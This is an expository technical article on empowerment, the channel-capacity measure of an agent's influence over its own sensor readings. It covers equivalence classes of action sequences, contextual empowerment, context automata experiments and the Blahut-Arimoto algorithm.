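# Empowerment and the equivalence classes of action sequences

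## Actions, sensors and channel capacity

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it will later sense. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world, as long as it has a set of actions to choose from and a sensor that registers something afterwards. The definition treats the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent puts information in by acting and gets some of it back by sensing, and its empowerment is the capacity of that channel, measured in bits.

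Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* proposed it as a general guide for agents that have no particular task, and mentioned in passing that an agent could treat action sequences with the same effect on its sensor as one "meta-action". Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, used the measure to evolve sensors and actuators (the parts that carry out actions) in simulation.

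### A utility function without a task

An adaptive system usually needs a utility function, a rule that scores situations so that the system can prefer some to others. Engineers write one for each system and task, then tweak it. Evolution has a similar difficulty, because a single wrong move can kill an animal, populations are finite and often small, and death gives very sparse feedback about which situations are good. Klyubin and colleagues guessed that some *local* and *universal* utility function might address this difficulty. An individual could work out such a function without a long history or global knowledge of the world, and the same definition would serve a bacterium and a chimpanzee.

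Homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar, comes close. The mechanism is general, but each group of organisms has evolved its own list of quantities to regulate. The three authors thought instead that sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person partly because each gives its owner more options for action. A later survey, *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), makes the same point using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in the house, and they decide this without simulating the rest of their lives with and without it.

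Empowerment builds on *mobility*, a measure from board games. In Othello, also sold as Reversi, a player's mobility is the number of legal moves available, and strategy improved sharply once players discovered that more mobility is better, other things being equal. Empowerment corrects two problems with counting moves. Several moves may lead to the same result, so the count overstates the player's options, and one move may lead to different results on different occasions, which the count ignores. The 2005 example is an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result, as far as it can perceive. This agent has no control, whereas one that can reliably bring about two states it can tell apart can choose between them.

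That leaves open what makes two results different. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page matters, but not if the feeling of the moving hand counts too. Klyubin and colleagues use only the agent's own sensor to decide whether results differ. A neurosurgeon might observe that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any consequence, the neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. This definition lets the agent estimate its empowerment, at least in principle, from data it already has, but it ignores effects outside the sensor's range, however large they are.

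The biological half of the proposal remains a hypothesis, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there was not yet a conclusive argument for the hypothesis.

### The loop, and why the actions must be free

The underlying model has three variables at each time step $t$: the sensor reading $S_t$, the action $A_t$, and the state $R_t$ of everything else, including the environment and the rest of the agent's body. $R_t$ determines $S_t$ (perhaps with some noise), $S_t$ influences $A_t$, and $A_t$ and $R_t$ together determine $R_{t+1}$. This cycle is called the *perception-action loop*. Actions affect the sensor only through $R$.

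Influence can't be reliably measured by recording the loop in ordinary operation and checking how well actions predict later readings, because the actions themselves depend on earlier readings. Suppose an animal retreats to its burrow whenever the sky darkens. Its retreats would correlate strongly with the sound of rain an hour later, even though the animal has no influence on rain.

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives a numerical example of this kind of error. In its toy model of an ice-cream shop, sales depend on warm weather and advertising, and warm weather also increases the number of people wearing shorts. That number carries about 0.56 bits of information about sales, while advertising carries about 0.41. Someone who used this measure to decide what to change would choose shorts over advertising, although getting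 more people to wear shorts would not increase sales.

The remedy is to *intervene*, which means setting the action from outside instead of letting the agent's controller choose it. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) gives the clearest account. It removes the controller, studies the "empty shell" that remains, and lets a random source independent of everything else in the system pick the actions. Any correlation between the source and the later sensor reading must then have come through the actions. The 2005 papers describe the same step as giving the agent "free will", and redraw the loop without the arrow from sensor to action.

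A standing worry about measures of this type, raised in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020), is that an intervention perturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes causal flows in the system left alone. This matters little for empowerment, which was only meant to describe what the agent could do. Measuring empowerment also does not always require experiments. Klyubin and colleagues note that when the whole state of the system is visible at successive steps, as in most simulations, ordinary records are enough to recover the causal effect of the actions.

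### Entropy, mutual information, capacity

A lamp with a push-button illustrates the definitions. Each press turns the lamp on if it is dark and off if it is lit. The agent can press the button or wait, and its sensor registers "lit" or "dark".

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) gives the example of a relay with two stable positions, which stores one bit.

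*Mutual information* is the uncertainty about one variable that goes away, on average, on learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Here $H(Y|X)$ is the entropy of $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose the lamp starts dark and the agent presses with probability 0.9. The reading then has 0.47 bits of entropy, and none remains once the action is known, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits. Now suppose the agent presses half the time and the button is faulty, doing the opposite of what it should one time in ten. The reading has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.47 bits remain once the action is known, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

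A *channel* is the table of probabilities $p(y|x)$, with one row for each input. In the table for the working lamp, the "press" row gives "lit" probability 1 and the "wait" row gives "dark" probability 1. The table does not include how often the agent presses.

*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The working lamp's channel has a capacity of 1 bit, reached when the agent presses half the time. An agent that presses nine times in ten gets 0.47 bits through the same channel, but the capacity is still 1 bit. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols, each representing 5 bits. At $n$ symbols per second, its capacity is $5n$ bits per second, even if the source feeding it never reaches that rate. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable drives the other. Capacity assumes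 full control of the input, which is partly why Klyubin and colleagues chose it.

A capacity of 0.53 bits can look odd for a single decision. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that capacity strictly describes repeated uses. Over many uses of the faulty button, a good enough code could convey close to 0.53 bits per use with very few errors, but an agent that faces the situation only once cannot use such a code. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic world, where capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart, and the agent can bring about any of them on the first try.

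### n-step empowerment

Many effects take more than one action to show up, so the definition runs over sequences. Let $A = (A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1})$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S = S_{t+n}$ the sensor reading at the end of it. The number $n$ is the *horizon*. The *n-step empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from one to the other:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s|a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s|a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s|a')}$$

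Each row $p(s|a)$ is the *outcome distribution* of one action sequence. The fraction compares that row with the average of all the rows, weighted by how often the agent would pick each sequence. If every sequence has the same outcome distribution, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the empowerment are both 0, as with the hundred useless actions. Because $p(a)$ is a distribution over whole sequences, the choice of the second action can depend on the choice of the first.

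For the lamp, starting dark, with $n = 2$:

| Action sequence | Probability of "dark" | Probability of "lit" |
|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | 1 | 0 |
| wait, press | 0 | 1 |
| press, wait | 0 | 1 |
| press, press | 1 | 0 |

Measured by mobility, the agent would have four options, or 2 bits. The agent's two-step empowerment is 1 bit, because the final sensor reading can take only two values.

Three choices are built into this definition, and each can change the number.

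The actions are *open-loop*, meaning the agent fixes them in advance and doesn't adjust them in response to what it senses along the way. Salge and colleagues defend this as a simplification that lets each sequence be treated as a single action with no internal structure. Philippe Capdepuy later extended the definition to agents that do respond to what they sense as they act, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from that extension.

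The calculation uses only the last sensor reading. The 2005 papers describe this as a simplification and note that the whole sequence of readings could be used instead. In the lamp example, including the readings after both the first and second actions would raise the empowerment from 1 bit to 2, because each of the four action sequences would leave a different record.

The outcome distributions also depend on the state of the world when the sequence begins, which the agent may not know. The agent's *context* is what it does know about that state. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to start lit or dark and the agent doesn't know which. Pressing once then gives "lit" half the time, and so does waiting, so the two rows are identical and the one-step empowerment is zero. An agent that can see the lamp first has 1 bit of empowerment whether the lamp starts lit or dark. Klyubin and colleagues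 defined *contextual empowerment* as the average over contexts of the empowerment in each, and showed that knowing the context never lowers empowerment.

In a deterministic world, empowerment can be computed by counting the reachable sensor readings. In a noisy one, an iterative algorithm that Richard Blahut published in 1972 finds the channel capacity.

### What the agent could do, and what it does

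The $p(a)$ that reaches the maximum in the definition is a distribution over action sequences used to score a state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a model of what the person or machine in question will do. It is easy to misread it that way, partly because a sentence in the 2005 papers calls it the distribution an agent "should follow", though only in order to get the most information into its sensor. An agent that *seeks* empowerment has a different aim. It scores the states its available actions would lead to by their empowerment and heads for the ones that score high.

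An action distribution that achieves channel capacity can include actions that an agent seeking high empowerment would avoid. Suppose the agent has a third action, which permanently unplugs the lamp, and the lamp starts plugged in and dark. Over one step, "wait" and "unplug" both lead to "dark" and "press" leads to "lit", so the empowerment is 1 bit. One distribution that achieves this assigns probability 1/2 each to "press" and "unplug". But once the lamp is unplugged, no action makes any difference, and empowerment stays at zero. An agent that prefers states of high empowerment will therefore never unplug the lamp. It also has no reason to press the button, and may wait forever, because empowerment is 1 bit whether the plugged-in lamp is lit or dark.

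*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *potential* empowerment, the capacity defined above, from *effective* empowerment, the mutual information that a particular way of behaving actually produces. A hiker who climbs to a summit from which many trails lead down, and stays there, has potential empowerment. One who sets out from the summit and takes different trails on different days shows effective empowerment. The paper credits the distinction to Capdepuy and notes that the two are sometimes conflated. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), potential empowerment measures how good a state is, and effective empowerment measures how good a set of policies is from that state.

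The phrase "empowerment maximisation" blurs this distinction. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no policy can raise empowerment at a given state, because empowerment is a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions. It then uses the phrase for training a policy both to approach the capacity, which is the second hiker's aim, and to visit states where the capacity is high, which is the first hiker's. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues had something else in mind. They listed two ways for an agent to become more empowered, moving to a better place or acquiring better sensors and actuators, and their experiments in that paper used the second.

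## When two action sequences count as one

The two-step table for the lamp has four rows, but only two different ones. "Wait, wait" and "press, press" both leave the lamp dark, and the other two sequences both leave it lit. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated their 2005 remark about "meta-actions" with a similar case, in which all the available sequences produce only two distributions over the sensor reading. They said the agent may then think of the sequences as just two meta-actions. Their companion paper calls such a group "one logical action". Neither paper proves anything about these groups, but the proofs are short.

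### Identical rows

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) writes the channel as a matrix with one row per action sequence. The start state, the horizon and the map from states of the world to outputs together determine every entry. Two sequences are equivalent when their rows agree in every column:

$$a \sim b \quad\text{if and only if}\quad p(s|a) = p(s|b) \text{ for every } s$$

Having equal rows is an equivalence relation because equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. It therefore sorts the sequences into classes, with each sequence in exactly one class. The notation $[a]$ denotes the class that contains $a$.

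Grouping sequences by similarity would not divide them as neatly. Suppose two sequences count as similar when their chances of lighting the lamp differ by at most 5 percentage points. A sequence with a 54% chance is then similar to one with 50% and to one with 58%, but the last two are not similar to each other, so someone has to decide where one group ends and the next begins.

Two action sequences must give the same probability distribution over sensor readings to count as one, but their readings can differ on a particular occasion. Tossing a coin with the left hand is equivalent to tossing it with the right for an agent that senses only which side lands up, even though two tosses often land differently. Pressing the faulty button and waiting can each end in either reading, but they aren't equivalent, because "lit" has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other.

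### Why merging loses no information

Let the agent choose sequences with any distribution $p(a)$. Its probability of choosing some member of class $c$ is the sum over the members, $q(c) = \sum_{a \in c} p(a)$. All the members share one row, $p(s|c)$, so the overall probability of each reading comes out the same from either table:

$$p(s) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s|a) = \sum_c q(c)\,p(s|c)$$

The same substitution works in the mutual information:

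$$I(A;S) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_s p(s|a)\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{p(s)} = \sum_c q(c) \sum_s p(s|c)\log_2\frac{p(s|c)}{p(s)} = I([A];S)$$

The inner sum has the same value for every member of a class, so only the class's total probability matters. An observer who already knows the class learns nothing more about the reading by finding out which member the agent carried out.

A table with one row per class also has the same capacity as the full table, so it gives the same empowerment. Every distribution over sequences gives a distribution over classes with the same mutual information, and every distribution over classes comes from some distribution over sequences, such as one that puts all of a class's probability on a single member. The maximum mutual information is therefore the same for both tables.

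The agent can therefore divide a class's probability among its members in any way. If the optimum gives positive probability to a class with more than one member, infinitely many distributions over sequences achieve capacity.

No coarser grouping preserves the mutual information for every $p(a)$. If a group contains two sequences with different rows and an agent picks each half the time, the reading carries some information about which sequence the agent picked but none about the group, which is always the same. Such a merger can sometimes leave the capacity unchanged, because the optimal $p(a)$ may not use every class.

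This equivalence concerns only information about the final reading. Klyubin and colleagues say the agent need not distinguish between sequences that form "one logical action" unless something else matters, such as the resources each action uses. "Press, press" and "wait, wait" lead to the same final reading, but only "press, press" wears out the button and briefly lights the room.

### How much K classes can convey

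With $K$ classes, the reading cannot reveal more about the class than there is to know about it:

$$I([A];S) \le H([A]) \le \log_2 K$$

Empowerment is therefore at most $\log_2 K$ bits. The mutual information equals $H([A]) - H([A]|S)$, so it reaches this bound only if $H([A]) = \log_2 K$, which requires the agent to choose all the classes equally often, and $H([A]|S) = 0$, which requires the reading to determine which class the agent chose. The second condition holds if each class always produces the same reading and no two classes share one.

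Empowerment can reach the bound even when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, though. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives the weaker condition that no outcome can follow from two different actions. If a button turned the lamp red or orange at random, and waiting left it dark, the agent would have a full bit of empowerment even though it couldn't predict which colour the button would produce.

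When different classes can produce the same outcome, the bound can be very loose. The faulty button has two classes, so the bound is 1 bit, but its capacity is only 0.53 bits. The gap is larger for a dial with eleven settings that light the lamp with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Each setting is its own class, so the bound is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. But the sensor has only two readings, which limits the capacity to 1 bit, and the agent can reach that limit by using only the two extreme settings.

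In a deterministic world the bound is exact. Each row has a single 1, so two sequences are equivalent exactly when they end in the same reading, and $K$ is the number of reachable readings. Salge and colleagues reach the same formula without using classes. The sequence determines the reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading, which is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely.

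*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) notes that the formula requires a starting point that determines everything the outcome depends on, including any random events along the way. If some of that is unknown, the table is noisy even if the world's laws are deterministic, and counting the reachable readings can overstate the agent's empowerment.

### A hundred actions with two results

Class size has no effect on capacity, but it has a large effect on the mutual information that an agent gets by choosing its actions uniformly. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks uniformly, the mutual information is

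$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

which is close to the value for an agent with no influence at all. The capacity is 1 bit. The agent reaches it by choosing the hundredth action half the time and any of the other 99 the rest of the time.

Choosing uniformly over actions gives each class a weight proportional to its size, here 0.99 and 0.01. Those sizes may reflect only how finely a designer divided up the agent's movements. If the designer added another 9,900 copies of the common action, the figure for uniform choice would drop to about 0.0015 bits, although the agent could still bring about the same two states. Capacity is calculated by maximising over the class weights, and even a class with a single member can have any weight from 0 to 1.

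Longer horizons make the problem worse, because the number of sequences grows exponentially and most of them often fall into one class. Jung and colleagues give an example with two actions and three states, one of which is a trap the agent cannot leave. From one of the other states, the two actions have different outcomes after one step, so both measures equal 1 bit. By five steps there are 32 sequences, and most of them end in the trap. Empowerment is still 1 bit, but the uniform figure has fallen to about 0.2 bits, which is what one would expect if only one of the 32 sequences avoided the trap.

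The paper explains this by saying that the maximisation assigns zero probability to actions with the same outcome. It is possible to reach the maximum that way, but the paper's own algorithm (Blahut's) keeps equivalent sequences equally probable, provided the probabilities are exact. It starts from a uniform distribution and repeatedly multiplies each sequence's probability by a factor that depends only on that sequence's row and the current average of the rows, so equivalent sequences always get the same factor. In the example with 100 actions, the 99 that share an outcome would each finish with probability 1/198.

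Merging the rows first gives the same answer from a smaller table. This could save a lot of time in the version for continuous worlds, where the running time grows with the square of the number of sequences. But comparing the rows still requires computing them first.

### Horizon, place and sensor

Whether two actions are equivalent depends on the horizon. Over one step from a dark, plugged-in lamp, "wait" and "unplug" are equivalent, since both end in "dark". Over two steps, "wait, press" ends in "lit", while "unplug, press" ends in "dark". Differences can also disappear as the horizon grows. "Wait" and "press" have different outcomes after one step, but "wait, unplug" and "press, unplug" both end in "dark".

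The classes also vary with the starting point. For an agent on a grid, a step north is equivalent to standing still if a wall blocks the way, but usually not otherwise. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that the "logical level" of an agent's actions may differ from place to place for reasons like this.

Their other paper from that year gives an example in which equivalence depends on the sensor. An agent moves around a grid and can push a box by walking into it. Suppose the box is in the next cell to the east. "East, north" and "north, east" bring the agent to the same cell, but only the first sequence moves the box, pushing it one cell east. The two sequences are equivalent if the sensor registers only the agent's position, but not if it also registers the box's position. In the latter case, Klyubin and colleagues found that the agent's empowerment rises as it gets closer to the box.

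A coarser sensor can merge classes but cannot split one, because two sequences that give the same distribution over detailed readings also give the same distribution over any summary of them. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, proves that the channel from actions to sensor has no more capacity than either the channel from actions to the state of the world or the channel from that state to the sensor. An agent with weak actuators or a poor sensor therefore has low empowerment, however good the other is.

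### What the agent knows before it acts

Two buttons control a light. One turns it on and the other turns it off, but a hidden switch, equally likely to be up or down, determines which does which.

| | Switch up | Switch down | Switch unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | on | off | on or off, probability 1/2 each |
| Button 2 | off | on | on or off, probability 1/2 each |

When the agent doesn't know the switch's position, the two rows are identical, so the buttons form one class and the agent has 0 bits of empowerment. When the agent knows the position, whether it is up or down, the buttons form two classes and the agent has 1 bit. Capdepuy uses an example with the same structure, an XOR gate in which the agent controls one input and the environment sets the other at random. The output carries no information about the agent's choice unless the agent knows what the environment did.

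So averaging over a hidden state can merge action sequences that differ in every one of the states being averaged. It can't separate sequences that are equivalent in each of those states, because they are also equivalent under any mixture of them.

Ignorance can increase the number of classes as well as reduce it, as Capdepuy's "line world" shows. An agent on a line of three cells can move left, move right or stay, and it stays where it is if it bumps into an end. When the agent knows that it is at the left end, "left" and "stay" are equivalent, which leaves two classes and 1 bit. Likewise, "right" and "stay" are equivalent at the right end. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, moving left takes it to the left or the middle cell, staying leaves it at the left or the right cell, and moving right takes it to the middle or the right cell, with even chances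 in each case. These three distributions differ, so there are three classes.

There are now three classes, so the agent has more meta-actions than before. But it has less control, with a capacity of only 0.58 bits, because each possible reading could have followed from two of the actions.

Even so, knowledge never lowers empowerment, whatever it does to the number of classes. Salge and colleagues place contextual empowerment, written $\mathfrak{E}(K)$, between two other quantities (here $K$ stands for the context, not the number of classes). *Context-free* empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}$, is the capacity of the table averaged over all states of the world. *State-dependent* empowerment is the capacity in a particular state $r$, and its average over states is $\mathfrak{E}(R)$. The three satisfy

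$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

This holds because mutual information is convex in the channel. For a fixed way of choosing actions, the average of several tables has mutual information no greater than the average of their separate mutual informations. An agent that knows which table applies can also choose its actions differently for each, which can raise that average but not lower it. The context must be something the actions under consideration don't influence, such as earlier readings.

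For the two buttons, a context that includes the switch's position gives 1 bit, the maximum, and a context with only the wallpaper's colour gives 0. Salge and colleagues define the best context as the one with the lowest entropy among those that reach $\mathfrak{E}(R)$. Here, the best context is the switch's position alone.

Capdepuy separates two ways in which a context helps. The agent can choose actions as before but be better at telling what they did, or it can adapt its choices to the context. The first kind of benefit can't exceed the number of bits the context contains about the state of the world. For the two buttons, one bit about the switch gives one bit of empowerment without changing how the agent presses the buttons. The total benefit may be larger than the information in the context, and Capdepuy did not find an upper limit on it.

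### The context automaton

An agent that can't see the hidden switch may still be able to work out its position. If it presses button 1 and the light comes on, the switch is up. As long as nobody moves the switch, the agent only has to remember this to have 1 bit of empowerment from then on.

An agent's complete record of actions and readings is the best context it could have, but the record soon becomes too large to use. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues proposed replacing it with a *context automaton*, a machine with a small number of internal states. After each action, the automaton uses the action and the resulting reading to move to a new state, which serves as the context. A good automaton raises contextual empowerment well above the context-free value. The agent can estimate both values from its own records, so nobody has to tell it which features of the world matter.

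The experimenters tried this on a Sony AIBO robot dog lying on a desk. Every two seconds the robot tilted its head to a random angle, and an infrared sensor in the head then measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Every 200 actions, the experimenters put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions, and the run lasted 1,000 actions. They divided the tilts and the distances into 2 to 15 bins each. For each combination of bin counts, an evolutionary search looked for the two-state automaton with the highest contextual empowerment.

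Context-free empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on the bins. The range was 0.61 to 2.15 bits with the true presence or absence of the book as the context, and 0.56 to 2.15 bits with the best automata. Where knowing about the book made a substantial difference, the search tended to find an automaton that did nearly as well. The automaton detected the book indirectly, although neither the search nor the robot had any data on when the book was there.

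Klyubin and colleagues deliberately chose an easy case. The book was the only outside factor they varied, it had two conditions, and the automaton had two states. They also had only 1,000 actions to fill a table of 450 cells, with 15 bins each for tilt and distance, and two contexts. Estimates of mutual information from so few samples tend to be too high, and splitting the samples by context makes this worse, so some of the gain with the finest bins may be spurious. The search did penalize automata whose state happened to correlate with the robot's next action, a correlation that a truly random choice of actions would rule out.

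Capdepuy later ran a harder test in simulation. The agent moved around an 8 × 8 grid with a sensor that detected only walls immediately to its north, east, south or west. In the middle of the grid, every move leads to the reading "no walls", so all four moves are equivalent there, but not near the edges. An agent that doesn't know where it is has 0.25 bits of empowerment over one step. This time the search was for automata with six states, and it used 100,000 steps of recorded experience.

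Computing the full contextual empowerment of every candidate is slow, so Capdepuy also tried a faster score that measures only the benefit from better telling actions apart, without changing the choice of actions. Over 100 trials of 1,000 candidates each, the two scores produced almost the same average gain, about 0.09 bits, and the second was roughly seven and a half times faster to compute. In longer searches, the best automaton found with the full calculation reached 0.42 bits, and its states corresponded to rough areas of the grid, most of them near corners. The best one found with the faster score reached 0.53 bits by keeping track of the agent's horizontal position. Capdepuy describes that automaton as atypical, but it shows that six states can achieve much more than the search with the full calculation found.

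## Noisy outcomes and the sequences that capacity uses

In a deterministic world, an agent with $K$ classes has $\log_2 K$ bits of empowerment. Noise can make empowerment much lower, because classes with different outcome distributions can produce the same readings.

### Overlapping readings

Suppose there are two classes and two readings, and each class gives the wrong reading with probability $\epsilon$. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Capacity*, give the capacity as $1 - h(\epsilon)$, where $h(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\epsilon$:

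$$h(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log_2 \epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log_2 (1-\epsilon)$$

The faulty lamp button has a capacity of $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits at an error rate of 10%, which the agent reaches by pressing it half the time. The capacity falls to 0.19 bits at an error rate of 25% and to 0.03 bits at 40%. There are two equivalence classes at every error rate below 50%, and they merge into one at 50%.

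Noise can also affect only one of the classes. Suppose waiting always leaves the lamp dark, but pressing lights it only half the time. Yang and colleagues' formula for this kind of channel gives a capacity of 0.322 bits, which the agent reaches by pressing 40% of the time and waiting, the more reliable action, 60% of the time.

The table of probabilities doesn't show where the noise comes from, which matters if the agent might learn to predict it. Suppose the faulty button's wiring is reversed one time in ten. An agent that could see the wiring would adjust and have a full bit. Suppose instead that one time in five the lamp is lit or dark at random, regardless of the button. Knowing this in advance wouldn't help on those occasions, so the agent would have 0.8 bits on average. Both mechanisms produce the same table, and Yang and colleagues show that 0.8 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible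 averages for it.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Most noisy tables have no convenient symmetry, and there is no general formula for the best way to choose the sequences. The standard method is an algorithm that Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

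The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Give every sequence a positive starting probability $p_0(a)$, usually the same for all.
2. Average the rows, weighted by the current probabilities, to get $p_k(s) = \sum_a p_k(a)\,p(s|a)$.
3. For each sequence, compute the divergence of its row from that average, $d_k(a) = D(p(\cdot|a)\,\|\,p_k)$.
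4. Multiply each probability by $2^{d_k(a)}$, then divide them all by their total so that they sum to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the capacity estimate is accurate enough.

The mutual information at any stage is the weighted average of the divergences, $\sum_a p_k(a)\,d_k(a)$. Each update therefore moves probability towards sequences whose outcomes differ more from the average.

On the channel with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state, one update is enough. From a uniform start, the class weights are 0.99 and 0.01, which are also the probabilities of the two states. The update multiplies the probability of each of the 99 actions by 1/0.99 and that of the remaining action by 1/0.01. Both class totals become 1, and rescaling makes them one half each. In any deterministic world, step 4 likewise divides each class's total by itself, so a single update makes all the reachable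 readings equally likely.

Equivalent sequences have the same divergence $d_k(a)$, so they get the same factor at every update. Only their starting probabilities determine how the final answer divides a class's probability among its members. Two members that start with probabilities in the ratio 3 to 1 finish in that ratio. A sequence that starts at zero stays there, which is why Salge and colleagues warn against starting any sequence at zero.

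Jung and colleagues stop when the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold between updates. That is usually good enough, but a small change does not prove that the estimate is close. A safer rule uses the fact that the capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the largest current divergence. The lower limit holds because capacity is a maximum. For the upper limit, let $p^*$ be an optimal choice of sequences, $r^*$ its average outcome distribution, and $q$ any distribution over readings. Then

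$$\sum_a p^*(a)\,D(p(\cdot|a)\|q) = C + D(r^*\|q) \ge C$$

so at least one sequence has a divergence from $q$ of $C$ or more.

Arimoto also proved a bound on his algorithm's error, which *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues, 2020) restates. With $m$ sequences and a uniform start, the error in the capacity estimate after $N$ updates is at most $(\log_2 m - H(p^*))/N$. Five steps with five actions give 3,125 sequences, so 1,200 updates guarantee an error below 0.01 bits. Doubling the horizon only about doubles the number of updates needed for this guarantee, but each update then has far more rows to process. The algorithm usually converges much faster than the bound guarantees.

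### The optimality condition

The algorithm settles when no update would change the probabilities, which requires every sequence still in use to have the same divergence. The full condition for an optimum is

$$D(p(\cdot|a)\|r^*) = C \text{ if } p^*(a) > 0, \qquad D(p(\cdot|a)\|r^*) \le C \text{ if } p^*(a) = 0$$

Nakagawa and colleagues note that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Moving a little probability to a sequence changes the mutual information at a rate equal to that sequence's divergence minus the current mutual information. The agent could therefore increase the mutual information by using a sequence more if its divergence were above $C$, or by using it less if its divergence were below $C$. Mutual information is concave in $p(a)$, so a choice of $p(a)$ that no small shift can improve is a global maximum.

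If an agent presses the button that works half the time with probability 0.4, the average outcome distribution is "dark" with probability 0.8 and "lit" with probability 0.2. The outcome distribution for "wait" diverges from this average by $\log_2(1/0.8)$, or 0.322 bits. The distribution for "press" diverges by $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.2)$, which is also 0.322 bits.

*On the Optimality of Time Division for Broadcast Channels* (2016) shows that every optimum has the same average outcome distribution $r^*$, even when the weights differ. For example, a dial with four settings might control four lamps in a ring. Each setting lights either its own lamp or the next one round, with equal probability. Using all four settings equally gives 1 bit, and so does choosing at random between two opposite settings, which never light the same lamp. Either way, each lamp lights a quarter of the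 time. Each setting is its own class, so even the class weights are not unique here.

*No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* (2012) proves that an optimal distribution gives every input a probability below $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%). This assumes that the agent has some influence, since every distribution is optimal when capacity is zero. In the table with one row per class, each class is an input, so its optimal probability is below this limit even if it contains nearly all the sequences.

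### Classes that get no weight

The agent with the faulty button now gets a third option, a switch that leaves the lamp lit or dark with equal probability. No other option has this outcome distribution, so the switch forms a third class, and $\log_2 3$ is 1.58 bits. But the average outcome under the old optimum was already half lit and half dark, so the new row's divergence from it is zero, while the old rows' divergence is still 0.531 bits. The condition holds with the switch at probability zero, so the capacity is still 0.531 bits.

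The algorithm starts with a probability of one third for each option. At every update, it multiplies the probabilities of "press" and "wait" by 1.44 and leaves the switch's unchanged, then rescales all three. The switch's probability falls to 26% after one update, 1.2% after ten and 0.03% after twenty. It never reaches zero, so a program that lists the sequences in use needs a cut-off.

The switch's row is an *outcome mixture*, a weighted average of other rows. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between pressing and waiting would produce the same distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that some optimum uses no outcome mixtures. Their argument relies on the fact that a mixture of different rows always diverges less from the average outcome than those rows do on average. Each of those rows has a divergence of at most $C$, so the mixture's divergence is below $C$, and no optimum can use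 it.

Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, shows that channel A can imitate channel B by randomising over A's inputs exactly when every row of B is a mixture of rows of A (counting each row as a mixture of itself). Two channels can imitate each other exactly when they share the same set of *extreme* rows, the distinct rows that are not mixtures of others. Nasser calls the number of these rows the *input-rank*. The dial with eleven settings, which light the lamp with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, has eleven classes but an input-rank of two, because an agent that can toss weighted coins could reproduce the nine middle settings from the two extremes.

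An extreme row can go unused too. Nakagawa and colleagues work through three tables with three readings. Two of the rows are always (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and only the third row varies:

| Third row | Its weight at the optimum | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.138 | 0.466 |
| about (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0.447 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) | 0 | 0.447 |

None of these third rows is a mixture of the other two, since any mixture of those would give the last reading a probability of 0.1. In the bottom row of the table, the unused sequence gives that reading a probability of 0.3. An agent that discarded the sequence would keep all its empowerment but lose its best way to get that reading.

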